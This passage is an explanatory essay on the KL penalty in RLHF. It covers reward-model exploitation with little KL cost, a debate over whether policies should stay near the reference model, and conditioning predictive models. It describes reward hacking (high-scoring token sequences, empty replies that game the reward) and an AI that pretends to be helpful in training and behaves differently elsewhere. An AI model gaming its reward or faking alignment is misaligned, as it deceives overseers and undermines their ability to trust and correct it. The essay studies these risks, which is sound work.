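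A large KL divergence can also come with little gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average response of Llama-2-chat, the reference model, but was extremely unlikely under that model. Using that sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 nats but the average reward by only about 0.02. KL therefore doesn't measure how much reward a model has gained or how hard that reward was to find.

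The practical danger depends on how heavy-tailed real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model on 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling on both random sequences and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The results looked light-tailed except for Starling on random sequences, which was ambiguous, but those inputs are the least like real responses. Rewards with an upper limit, such as a 0/1 check, can't cause the extreme problem.

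If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, lowering β can make the optimum's average true value as high as desired. But Kwa and colleagues expect errors in practice to depend on true value, and they have no such guarantee for that case. They also point out that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Their theorem shows that a small KL is not enough for safety, but it isn't evidence that real models have failed in this way.

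A commenter in the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* reaches a similar view by intuition, expecting the penalty to keep individual sentences natural without restraining long-term plans. A model could then write fluent paragraphs that lead to exploiting its reward. Cohen and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because their models could keep giving empty replies with almost no increase in KL.

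### Should a model stay near its reference?

How developers read the objective also affects what they should want from training. Korbak and colleagues treat the tilted distribution as the goal, and consider a model that always gave the single best response undesirable even if its reward were perfect. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of learning from human feedback, disputed this in a 2022 online discussion of their work. He agreed that choosing a target and reaching it are separate problems, but argued that developers should often aim for a policy with no randomness. He reasoned that a model should give the output that looks best given its beliefs, which rules out choosing at random.

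Christiano accepted that variety can help when a developer samples many answers to one problem. But the developer could reward variety directly, such as by asking for a solution that works if all the previous attempts failed. He saw closeness to the original distribution as more of a hack than a principle. In his view, the KL penalty is mainly useful during training because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast for the reward model to keep up.

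Korbak replied that text written by people may have value that a reward model doesn't capture. If pretraining has already brought the model close to human preferences, the reward only has to specify a small correction and be accurate on text resembling the pretrained model's. He also suggested that the disagreement was partly about what a language model is for. Someone building a decision-maker may care about the original distribution only as a means to an end, while someone building a source of knowledge may want to preserve it.

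Korbak's reply relies on the reward being imperfect, so it supports randomness as protection against errors in the reward but doesn't show that a random policy would be better under a perfect reward. Christiano seems right that it wouldn't be for a task with a single attempt and a fixed, fully specified reward, since randomising over worse answers can't raise the average reward. Information-theoretic bounded rationality recommends a random choice only because it adds a penalty for processing information, and a fine-tuned network doesn't save computation by choosing randomly.

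*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a different reason to preserve the reference distribution. It argues that a pretrained language model may be best understood as predicting what text the world would produce, and that developers could use such a model more safely by conditioning it on carefully chosen observations than by turning it into an agent with goals of its own. For example, the model could predict what a researcher would write a year into a project. Developers can supply the condition through a prompt or by fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

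In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that RLHF produces a conditioned version of the pretrained model rather than an agent. They say that Korbak and colleagues' result would help ensure this if it held in practice, but they cite mode collapse as a sign that real models depart from it. Lost variety doesn't necessarily show such a departure, because a graded reward and a small β can concentrate the target distribution itself. A clearer sign is a failure to preserve the reference model's relative odds between equally rewarded answers.

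A small β also makes the Bayesian interpretation less natural. One reader of their work compared it to seeing each piece of evidence 50 times. Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and two texts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. At β = 1, tilting favours the first by a factor of 1.8, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.02, the factor is 1.8⁵⁰, or about 6 trillion. To keep updates reasonable, Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the logarithm of a human probability estimate as the reward, or at least capping the reward.

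Even if a model matched the tilted distribution on the training prompts, the condition would still be ambiguous. A model rewarded for helpfulness might predict text from a helpful AI or from an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Both could give the same responses in training and behave differently elsewhere. A small approximation gap would therefore support Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis without confirming it. The gap matters less to Christiano, who doesn't treat the tilted distribution as the goal and sees a departure from it as a problem only if the model's answers get worse or its training becomes harder to control.
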